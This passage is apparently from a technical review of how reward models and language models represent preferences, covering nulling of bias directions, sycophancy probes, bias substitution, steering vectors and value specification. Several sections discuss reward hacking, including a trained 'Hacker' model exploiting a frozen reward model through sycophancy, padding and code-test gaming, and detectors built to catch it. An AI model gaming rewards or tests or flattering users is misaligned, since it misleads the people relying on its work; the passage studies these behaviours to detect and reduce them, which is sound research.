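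The test depends heavily on which vector the researcher nulls. Nulling the difference between the two groups' averages makes the averages equal, and a logistic regression can't separate groups with equal averages on the data it is fitted to. Removing one direction is therefore always enough to remove the linear information about a yes-or-no label from a given dataset, however many features are involved. If the second classifier fails on that data after one round, this doesn't show that the model has only one feature.

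The numbers also don't fit the division well. Fein and colleagues classify sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as complex, but their second classifiers average 0.55 for it, compared with 0.63 for length. In the Skywork Qwen 0.6B model, the AUROC for position fell from 0.889 to 0.511, even though nulling hardly reduced the position bias. The two experiments nulled different vectors, which may explain part of the mismatch, but how well a direction can be read is evidently a poor predictor of whether removing it will fix the bias.

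### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the clearest example of a bias that nulling did not remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With that sentence added, the five models favored the user's answer on 24% to 63% of the questions.

The probe was built by comparing responses that agreed with the user's suggestion with responses that gave another answer. The table shows the effect of nulling the probe, with equal weight on each of four datasets. The first two columns cover questions that the model got right without a suggestion, and the last two cover questions that it got wrong without one.

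| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user, before | After | Sides with a right user, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |

Nulling agreement in a reward model also removed helpful agreement, from which Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is mixed up with useful signals. We would expect that loss even if agreement were a completely separate feature. Suppose the model adds three points to an answer that agrees with the user. If the correct answer would otherwise lead by two points, a user's wrong suggestion wins by one, and removing the bonus fixes the error. If the correct answer would otherwise trail by one point, a user's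 correct suggestion puts it ahead by two, and removing the bonus brings the error back. After a clean deletion, users' suggestions should therefore almost never cause errors or correct them.

The better evidence of entanglement is that the models kept siding with wrong users after nulling. The AllenAI model hardly changed in how often it did this, while its helpful agreement fell by 54 points. Nulling removed something that mattered much more when the user was right than when the user was wrong.

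Part of the difficulty may lie in the training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy to annotators who favour responses that endorse the user's beliefs. A reward model that learns this preference is predicting its annotators accurately. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The increase is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the language model agrees with a false belief, so it almost disappears when the model nearly always corrects the user. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy much more in one language model than in another.

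One paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward and derives the smallest correction that prevents sycophancy from rising. It defines sycophancy as agreement with a *false* belief, so applying the correction requires knowing when the user is wrong. A vector for agreement in general doesn't contain that information.

### When one bias replaces another

Even if a quality is removed cleanly from a reward model, training a language model on the edited score can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing one bias can shift optimisation towards others that correlate with it.

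A small example shows how this can happen without any change in the credit for the second quality. Training with a penalty for drift ideally multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the features of a language model's responses follow a normal distribution, the average of feature j shifts by

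(1/β) × the sum over all features k of (covariance of j and k) × (weight on k).

Suppose β is 1, and length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. If longer responses tend to hedge more, so that the covariance is −0.5, training raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Removing the weight on length changes that increase to 1. If the covariance is +0.5 instead, removing the weight on length lowers the increase in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

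The reward model and the edit are identical in both cases, so no test of them on a fixed set of responses can distinguish the cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even for a test that uses people's true preferences, because the outcome also depends on which language model is trained. They reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough about the trained models to rule out substitution.

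In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the Skywork V2 Llama reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions with free-form answers. The last row measures how well the model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is right.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
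|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the largest penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate, while its sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confidence. But they did not measure whether the reward model gave more credit for confidence in the trained model's responses, and confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may instead have discouraged the model from writing things that help it answer correctly.

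The largest penalty also did much more than remove a bias. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, and the smaller penalty more than reversed that, with no clear harm at this sample size. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can cause damage that MMLU doesn't detect. It is weaker evidence that removing only the excess credit for length would cause such damage.

Lamparth and colleagues also compared nulling with a method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model is usually used to choose among responses to the *same* prompt, and among those responses, subtracting the curve raised the average correlation from 0.103 to 0.116. Nulling a probe built from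 long and short AlpacaEval responses reduced it to 0.035. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to math problems, nulling raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

### Whether sycophancy and length overlap

Lamparth and colleagues cite *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that biases are linked, describing sycophancy and length exploits as occupying "nearly identical regions" of a reward model's activation space. Beigi and colleagues trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model. They also trained a small neural network, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's responses from the reward model's final activations.

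Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length exploits detected the other with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming, where a model exploits the tests instead of solving the problem, reached only 0.55 to 0.62. The overlap between sycophancy and length meant that using an Auditor trained on length to reduce suspicious rewards also lowered sycophancy, from 72.4% to 42.1%.

This kind of transfer could occur even if sycophancy and length don't share a feature. The genuine examples were preferred responses from existing datasets, while the Hacker wrote all the exploits, so an Auditor could partly be detecting the Hacker's writing. That would produce the same pattern of transfer, because sycophantic and padded answers are both ordinary prose and code looks different. Testing the Auditors on honest responses written by the Hacker's base model would help separate these explanations.

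Exploits can also spread between domains even when detectors barely transfer between them. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite relationship between sycophancy and length. In 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, the responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. How sycophancy relates to length seems to depend on the kind of text, as we would expect if the two occur together in the data rather than sharing one direction.

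The Auditor experiments add to the evidence that reward models discard useful information. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89 on the reward model's own scale, so the score barely distinguished them. The Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine ones and 0.21 for the exploits.

### Methods that aim for a clean separation

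Other researchers report that they can remove several biases and make the reward model more accurate. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, train a network like a sparse autoencoder in which one feature is assigned to each named quality, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. Rewritten responses that differ in that quality teach the feature what to represent. For each quality, the method finds the direction C in which activations vary together with the feature, then edits the reward direction:

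w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, this is the same as nulling C. For each quality, the method chooses the λ that makes the largest change while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. For a new dataset, it selects the qualities that most affect the scores, without needing labels that show which responses people preferred.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 points on a set of chatbot comparisons, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. These are large gains for a change to one vector. But in the chatbot comparisons, at least, style favours the worse response in every pair, and one reward model started at 20.3% accuracy, far below chance. A model that unfairly penalised good style would also improve on such pairs, so the gains don't rule out overcorrection.

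A single edit achieved 74 to 87% of the combined gain on each benchmark. Either one bias dominates each dataset, or the directions for different biases overlap so much that removing one removes part of the others. Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to select responses and to train language models. The resulting responses were less verbose and less sycophantic, and an AI judge rated their quality as comparable. This is closer to the evidence Lamparth and colleagues ask for, though a test for overconfidence would also be useful.

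Retraining a reward model can remove preferences that editing one direction would miss, such as one for medium-length responses. If short and long responses get the same low score, comparing them won't reveal the relevant direction.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, address this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, whether or not the relationship is linear. They train the reward model to maximise

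I(predicted choice; prompt and responses) − λ × I(predicted choice; bias),

where the bias is a property of the pair, such as which response is longer. Neither quantity can be computed exactly. For the first, they use the ordinary Bradley–Terry training objective. For the second, another network tries to predict the bias from the final activations of both responses, and training penalises the reward model when those activations make the prediction easy.

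Li and colleagues report lower bias and better-trained language models in tests on length, sycophancy and formatting. But their penalty pushes the activations to lose information about the bias, which an unbiased score doesn't require. A score can be independent of length even if the activations encode length. If detailed answers are both longer and better, activations with no information about length must also lose some information about quality.

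Beigi and colleagues compared their Auditor with two earlier methods that change the reward model's representation. One trains separate heads for length and quality, and the other compresses the activations to discard irrelevant information. On a summarisation task, ordinary PPO increased Llama 3.1 8B's average response length from 142 to 341 tokens. The two earlier methods limited the average to 192 and 206 tokens, and the Auditor limited it to 157. All three methods prevented most of the added length while keeping overlap with reference summaries between 23.9 and 25.0, close to the 24.1 for ordinary PPO.

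### Why a linear fix can fail

The simplest explanation for a failed deletion is a badly chosen probe. Suppose the padded answers in the two-dimensional example were also half a unit more correct. The difference between the averages would then be (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1.1, 0.8), and nulling it would leave a reward direction of about (0.09, −0.12). The reward for correctness would fall from 0.8 to 0.09, even though the model represents length and correctness separately. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem for length by padding answers that were already correct. Similarly, their agreement probe would need examples in which the suggestions are right as often as the alternatives.

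If agreement consists of several features, such as deference, praise and repeating the user's answer, a probe built from one kind of example should work on that kind and fail on others. The paper's probe used bare statements of an answer, so it could miss flattery altogether. If so, each added probe built from another kind of agreement should reduce the bias further.

The effect of agreement may also depend on whether the user is right. If agreeing adds three points to the reward when the user is wrong and one point when the user is right, the average effect is two points, assuming equal numbers of each case. Removing that average leaves a one-point bonus for agreeing with a wrong user and a one-point penalty for agreeing with a right one. The AllenAI model's results look much like this, as harmful agreement changed little and helpful agreement fell sharply.

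A reward model could still represent that dependence linearly, with a separate direction for "agrees with a wrong user". The classifiers trained to separate agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones tested for something similar, and their AUROC was at most 0.77. But they compared responses across different questions, and differences between questions can hide the signal. Similarly, Kirin's probe did much worse when it labelled replies singly than when it ranked pairs. Repeating the test with difference vectors, using the same question with a right and a wrong suggestion, would show whether the final layer contains a direction worth nulling or whether the fix has to come from earlier layers.

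## Changing behaviour by adding a preference vector

Steering changes an activation h to h + c·v, where v is the steering vector and c is its strength, instead of removing a direction as nulling does. Unlike probing, steering tests whether later layers respond to the direction. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, because adding any large enough vector changes what a model writes.

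*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output. A fixed steering vector is therefore a very small kind of fine-tuning, though its effect can still depend on the prompt. At the final layer of a reward model, adding any vector changes the score almost in proportion to the vector's size, so the informative experiments are on language models.

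### Which task a model picks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete, using 6,000 tasks that included ordinary chat requests, math problems and harmful requests. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, much as the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities of unseen tasks, and 0.83 when the training data contained no tasks on the same topic.

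A probe could do this by recognising the kinds of task the model usually picks. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they added an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite, the change in the probe's score for tasks about that subject correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

To test steering, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 and at strengths up to 6% of the average length of an activation. The probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 when the vector was subtracted from its tokens to about 0.99 when it was added. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other wasn't, and a random vector had no effect. They chose the range of strengths after seeing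 the results, partly to keep the replies coherent, but such a large effect can't come from that choice.

The effect was less symmetrical when Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks. Subtracting the vector could make the model reject that task every time, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that the model's preference for most harmless tasks is already strong, which leaves little room to increase it.

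Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, but the probe generalised best at layer 32. By then the model may already have used the preference information to make its choice, even though the activations still contain it.

### One direction for several personas

Gilg and colleagues also prompted Gemma to play six characters with different tastes. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. If the probe had tracked only the assistant's tastes, its correlation would have been negative.

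A correlation of 0.24 is weak, though, and it could arise without any shared representation of value. Suppose both characters like creative tasks but disagree strongly about harmful ones. A probe that detects creativity more accurately than harm could predict the evil character's choices even though the two characters' preferences conflict overall.

Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma pairs of harmful and harmless replies on the same topic. On average, the probe scored the harmful reply 4.52 points lower than the harmless one under the assistant and 1.15 points higher under the evil character. They then trained a probe on a separate text-embedding model, which processes the same conversation but doesn't play the character. That probe's gap shrank from 3.23 points under the assistant to 1.01 under the evil character but didn't reverse. The wording of the conversation may therefore explain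 part of the change in Gemma, but apparently not the reversal.

The steering results are stronger evidence of a shared direction. Averaged over the six characters, the same vector moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. Adding it to a task made every character more likely to pick that task, including the evil one. If the vector were a fixed sum of descriptive features that the assistant favours, such as harmlessness, it should have made the evil character less likely to pick the task. It seems that earlier layers give each task a value that depends on the character, and that later layers use this value to choose. In the same way, a reward model could handle weights that change from prompt to prompt.

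The vector might still represent something closer to "do this one" than "this is good", and comparing it with a random vector doesn't rule that out. Steering open-ended replies provides some evidence against this interpretation. In a few examples, the vector seemed to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian.

Several perpendicular probes also predicted the model's preferences, so Gilg and colleagues don't claim that the direction is unique. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe predicted preferences for unseen tasks even better than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering along its direction had no comparable effect. Probes also barely transferred between that model's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. One possible explanation is that Gemma, being smaller, compresses different characters' preferences into a common space.

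These utilities describe the model's own choices, not human preference. The probe's score for a harmful reply depends on which character the model is playing, whereas people's opinion of the reply doesn't. A developer who used this direction as a reward would train the model towards whatever its current character favours.

The result is still relevant to reward models because it shows that a network can represent very different considerations on one scale that affects its behaviour. The probe responded to harm, topic and instructions, and also separated true statements from false by about 1.9 standard deviations, though Gilg and colleagues had trained it only on choices between tasks. This makes a single quality feature more plausible in a model trained to judge responses.

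### Expected success is not quality either

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) examines a different internal signal. Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict, from a model's activations, whether the model would reach the correct answer. They then discarded the activation entries with the smallest weights in that network. Less than 1% of the entries were enough to predict success about as well as all of them. They call these entries value neurons.

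Setting the top 1% of these entries to zero in a single layer reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a math benchmark from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing the same number of random entries left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on school math from 93.0% to 52.8% but changed results on two tests of factual recall by less than four points.

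These entries predict the model's own chance of success, which is a poor measure of what people want from a response. An honest explanation of why a problem is too hard could be the best available reply even when the predicted chance of success is low. It is also unclear why removing this prediction in layer 5 would reduce the model's accuracy in mathematics to 1.2%, since a model should be able to solve a problem without predicting whether it will succeed.

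The entries may also have other functions. Factual recall needs only a short answer, while a math problem needs a long solution, so general damage to long answers would produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues describe the causal evidence as preliminary and note that the entries might overlap with those that have unusually large values. Raising and lowering the entries by small amounts, as in Gilg and colleagues' experiment, would be a gentler test than setting them to zero.

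### Steering towards better responses

Writing a response takes hundreds of decisions, unlike choosing between two tasks, and what makes a response better varies by prompt. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested whether one vector is enough to improve responses. They averaged the difference vectors of 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and added the average at every token. They also made a version of the vector from SAE features.

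For comparison, they trained an adapter, a single-layer network that uses the activation at each token to select which SAE features to strengthen or weaken, so its steering depends on the input. The table shows the loss on unseen preference pairs under SimPO, the training objective.

| Method | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| No steering | 6.99 |
| Best fixed vector from activations | 5.64 |
| Best fixed vector from SAE features | 5.39 |
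| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 2.19 |

The loss for a pair is −log sigmoid(10d − 5), where d is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A model with no preference, which gives both responses in every pair the same average, would have a loss of 5.01. Even the best fixed vector left Gemma with a higher loss than this, while the adapter's loss was much lower.

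The fixed vector may have caused even less of the fall in loss than the table suggests. With the vector from activations, the loss was 5.69 at the lowest strength tested and 5.64 at twenty times that strength. If the vector had caused the fall from 6.99, we would expect a low strength to reduce the loss much less than a high one. Most of the fall might come from some other difference between the two evaluations. A run with the strength set to zero would test this.

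Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a single vector cannot represent preferences on such varied data. They may be right, but they tested only averages of difference vectors, and training might find a better fixed vector. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) learns one directly from preference pairs, because averages can be noisy. Ferrao and colleagues also point out that linear probes reached only 54.75% accuracy on their data. But those probes labelled responses one at a time, and Kirin's probe was also much less accurate at labelling single responses than at ranking pairs.

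#### Style or substance

Since the adapter works through SAE features, Ferrao and colleagues could check which ones it relies on. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into "style" features, such as punctuation, lists and length, and "alignment" features, such as honesty, ethics and safety. Disabling the adapter's changes to style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter mainly learned to use presentation as a proxy for quality.

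The contrast was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. With both disabled, the loss was 4.10, compared with 6.09 for the unsteered model, so over half of the improvement from steering came from features in neither group. Some of those features could represent substance, because the alignment group leaves out factual knowledge and most subject matter.

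Ferrao and colleagues also trained a new adapter without the style features. In the larger model, the loss was 2.62, almost as low as before, but in the smaller model it was 3.90. Using style seems to have been the easiest way to reach a low loss in both models, but in the larger one another way worked nearly as well.

A low loss didn't produce good responses. On AlpacaEval, the adapter reduced the win rate of Gemma 2 9B from 34.7% to 0.2%, and some of the smaller model's responses ran words together without spaces. The loss depends only on the probabilities of existing responses, so a model can have a low loss without being able to write a sensible response. Training without the style features raised the larger model's win rate only to 5.6%.

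Input-dependent steering can avoid ruining the text. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues) uses preference data to work out which SAE features to adjust when particular features appear in the prompt, and changes only features that are already active at the current token. It reports better MT-Bench scores in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 8B, and competitive results on AlpacaEval.

The poor results with fixed vectors are only weak evidence against a single quality feature, because a fixed vector could also fail to improve responses in a model that has one. Suppose one direction represents how good the response is so far. Pushing the activation along it would make later layers compute as if the response were already good, but wouldn't supply facts the model needs to write a better one, such as the number of moons of Mars. The direction could still be useful for judging responses or choosing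 between tasks.

### When a fixed vector is enough

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, report much better results with a fixed vector. They average the difference vectors of about 100 preference pairs and add the result at one layer. At suitable strengths, this improved several models' scores on school math and programming without lowering them in other areas. The steered models also outscored models trained with DPO or SimPO in both math and programming.

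The two studies are compatible, since La Cava and Tagarelli use a separate vector for each domain. We would expect math and code to need different vectors if the qualities that matter, or their weights, change with the kind of prompt. La Cava and Tagarelli also measure the answers the model writes, whereas Ferrao and colleagues measure the fixed vectors only by their preference loss. A vector could help with math by making the model work more carefully, without making a good poem more probable.

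One vector can work for all pairs of chosen and rejected answers only if the difference vectors of different pairs point the same way. La Cava and Tagarelli argue that one vector can work because the activations for chosen and rejected answers often have a low cosine similarity, but this shows only that the two activations in a pair point in very different directions.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun measured how closely difference vectors agree in direction, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat was more reliable for behaviours whose difference vectors agreed more closely. It was also more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average difference. The same measurement within and between UltraFeedback's topics would show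 whether the dataset needs several vectors or whether even a single topic lacks a consistent direction.

Small interventions can also work when parts of the model have opposing effects on a behaviour. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) set the output of one component at a time, such as an attention head, to zero and measured how much the model's preference for a target behaviour changed. On the same input, some components supported the behaviour and others opposed it, and some components supported it on one input but opposed it on another. DPO could weaken the opposing components, but it didn't always eliminate their effect.

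Zhang and colleagues then trained small additions to a few of these components without changing the model's weights. The additions had between 256 and 16,384 trainable parameters, compared with billions in the models. The researchers report results competitive with DPO on three tasks: answering from a supplied document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, continuing film reviews with a given sentiment, and summarising posts. The DPO models already existed and had been trained with different data and amounts of computation, so the comparison is rough.

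These tasks each have their own specified preference, so they don't test whether one small change can improve responses in general. Some of the additions were constant vectors, while others depended on the component's current output. Comparing the two kinds on a mixture of all three tasks would be a good test of how much a constant vector can achieve.

### Whether preference training adds a constant vector

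If preference training itself did little more than add a vector, fixed steering should be able to replace it. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO works roughly this way. Their argument starts from how a language model chooses its next token. It has a vector e for each token in the vocabulary, and from the final activation h it computes

log P(token) = h·e − log Z,

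where Z is a sum over the whole vocabulary that makes the probabilities add up to one. For two candidate tokens after the same text, h and Z are the same, so Z cancels:

log P(preferred) − log P(rejected) = h·(e_preferred − e_rejected).

Training raises this difference most efficiently by moving h along v = e_preferred − e_rejected. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO shifts activations in nearly the same direction for every prompt.

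This doesn't follow, because v depends on the two tokens. If the better answer about Mars starts with "Two" and the worse one with "Great", v is the vector for "Two" minus the vector for "Great". For another prompt the tokens may be "No" and "Sure", which give a different v. A common direction would require these differences to point in similar directions across the dataset.

The formula also stops working after the first token at which the responses differ, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) explain in *MetaSteer*. From then on, the model is continuing two different texts, so it has two activations, h_A and h_B, and two sums, Z_A and Z_B. The gap at the next position is

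h_A·e_A − h_B·e_B − (log Z_A − log Z_B),

which no single vector determines. The log-probability of a whole response adds up such terms over all its tokens, and the first differing token may be one of hundreds.

Raina and colleagues also have experimental evidence that doesn't depend on this argument. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and measured how training shifted its final-layer activation for each prompt. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. Adding a preference vector to the original model's activations improved its ratings up to a point. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations nearly restored the original behaviour.

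These similarities are very high, but they still allow changes specific to each prompt. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies in directions other than the average. The measurements also use activations computed from the prompt alone, before the response begins. A base model that learns to reply like an assistant might need much the same shift at that point for every prompt, whatever it later writes. So the large shared component could represent "start a helpful reply", and the small remainder could contain what distinguishes a good reply from a bad one.

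This may be why the result seems to conflict with that of Ferrao and colleagues, whose fixed vectors fell far short of full fine-tuning. Their loss covers every token of both responses. A direct test would be to compute the average shift from DPO over all response tokens, add it to the original model, and measure how much of DPO's improvement in loss this reproduces.

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe. A nearly constant shift at the final layer can't establish this. The final layer's activations are used to predict the next token, so changes in what the model represents as true could occur in earlier layers and be hard to see in the final one.

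Instead of adding a constant vector, Jafari and colleagues use DPO to train small changes to the model's attention weights, so the shift in activations depends on the text. Across six models, this method scored higher overall than the best reference method on benchmarks for steering concepts and the response's language, but on a personality benchmark it scored higher for only three models. The best reference method on the concept benchmark was prompting, so that comparison doesn't measure the advantage over a fixed vector.

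### When steering one value moves another

A developer may want to steer several qualities at once, or one quality without affecting the rest. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, using climate policy questions and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. For each value, they averaged the activations under a prompt emphasising it and subtracted the average under a neutral prompt. The four directions overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B.

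Pan and colleagues' correction uses the overlap matrix G, whose entries are the dot products between the steering directions d₁, d₂, …. For requested emphases w = (w₁, w₂, …), the simple method adds w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, which changes the activation's projection onto each direction by the corresponding entry of Gw. Pan and colleagues first multiply w by the inverse of G, so the projections change by exactly w.

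The earlier directions for correctness, (1, 0), and length, (0.6, 0.8), have an overlap of 0.6, so adding one unit along the correctness direction also raises the projection onto the length direction by 0.6. The correction adds 1.56 units of correctness and subtracts 0.94 units of length, which gives the vector (1, −0.75). Adding this vector raises the projection onto correctness by 1 and leaves the projection onto length unchanged.

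But whether this prevents spillover depends on how later layers read the activation. The correction works if they project it onto (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If they instead use vectors that avoid interference, (1, −0.75) for correctness and (0, 1.25) for length, then adding (1, 0) already raises correctness by 1 without changing length. The corrected vector would raise correctness by 1.56 and lower length by 0.94.

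Pan and colleagues had AI judges compare steered and unsteered responses from Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how often the judges thought the steered response emphasised the target value more, and the average of the same measure across the other three values. If steering had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

| How they built the directions | Target, uncorrected | Target, corrected | Others, uncorrected | Others, corrected |
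|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many prompts | 55.2% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| Main direction of variation | 53.3% | 57.5% | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| One pair of prompts | 52.1% | 53.4% | 48.2% | 46.9% |

The net steering effect is the result for the target value minus the average for the other values. For the averaged directions, the correction raised this effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from the other values, which fell from close to 50% to below it. The uncorrected vectors apparently didn't increase emphasis on the other values, despite their large overlap, and the correction suppressed those values. This fits with later layers partly avoiding interference, although a response with more text about one value may also have less room for the others.

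For the directions of greatest variation, the correction instead increased emphasis on the target without changing the other values. So overlap between steering directions can weaken control, but the size of the overlap poorly predicts how much the other values will change.

Some of the overlap may also come from the prompts. Each averaged direction comes from comparing a prompt that asks for a particular emphasis with a neutral one, so all four could share a component for taking a strong position. Comparing the four kinds of prompt with one another, instead of with a neutral one, would remove that component before calculating G.

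Pan and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect which values a question involves. The probe directions were nearly perpendicular to the averaged directions, with cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.09. Pan and colleagues describe the probe directions as having no causal effect, but the judges found that they increased emphasis on the target in 55.5% of comparisons, about as often as the uncorrected averages did.

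Training can also produce separate adjustments for different qualities. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B separately for helpfulness and verbosity, then added the two weight changes together in different proportions. The changes were nearly perpendicular in most layers. That alone is weak evidence that the qualities are separate, because two unrelated changes to millions of weights would be nearly perpendicular too.

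The behaviour of the combined models is more informative. Erdogan's main method replaces the model with a linear approximation, in which the two changes' effects on the outputs add up by construction. With this method, varying the proportions of the two changes traded helpfulness against verbosity smoothly, as scored by a reward model on 100 prompts. With ordinary DPO, which doesn't use the approximation, helpfulness collapsed or changed abruptly in some combinations that gave verbosity up to five times its normal weight. Separate adjustments can therefore interfere when they are large, even if they are almost perpendicular.

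## What each answer means for specifying values

Value specification means stating what an AI system should aim at. Developers who train on human preferences do this indirectly, by choosing whom and what to ask and using a reward model to turn the answers into a target. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% never defined or described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 91% didn't identify the people whose values they meant. Their method probably inflates the 82% figure, since they collected papers that cite four well-known ones, mainly about training on human feedback.

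How much control a developer has over the target depends partly on which hypothesis about preference is true.

### If quality is a single feature

If a model represented overall quality as one feature, a developer could measure it for any response, track it during training and compare it between models. People wouldn't first have to agree on a list of virtues. But training the model to increase that measurement would encourage reward hacking.

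Suppose the readout equals a response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores four points above the mean is then only about two points better than the mean on average, because half of the difference is error. Higher scores still mean better responses in this example. Quality starts to fall when the readout rewards something harmful that the model can keep increasing, such as padding. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments in which training against a learned reward eventually lowered the score from a separate "gold" reward model.

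The single feature would also reflect the annotators' average judgment, and a developer couldn't adjust one part of that judgment separately. If annotators preferred responses that agreed with them, the readout would include that preference. The developer could subtract a separate measure of agreement, but the target would then no longer be the single feature.

Training on a single verdict per comparison may also narrow what a model learns over repeated rounds. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o infer which of 25 qualities, such as conciseness or vividness, lay behind each choice. As the model trained on verdicts about its own responses, the mix of qualities moved further from the original mix. Their method assigns qualities to new prompts in the original proportions and asks the model to respond with those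 qualities. It raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 7.66 points, 2.11 points more than repeated DPO did.

### If the score is a fixed sum of features

With a fixed sum, people can list the weights, argue about them and change them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward of this kind from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the document into 329 rubric items, each with its own scale, and used 89 of them. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of responses on those items, then ranked the same responses by how well they followed the constitution. The reward is

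r = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₈₉φ₈₉,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the item scores, and the weights β are those that best predict the model's own rankings.

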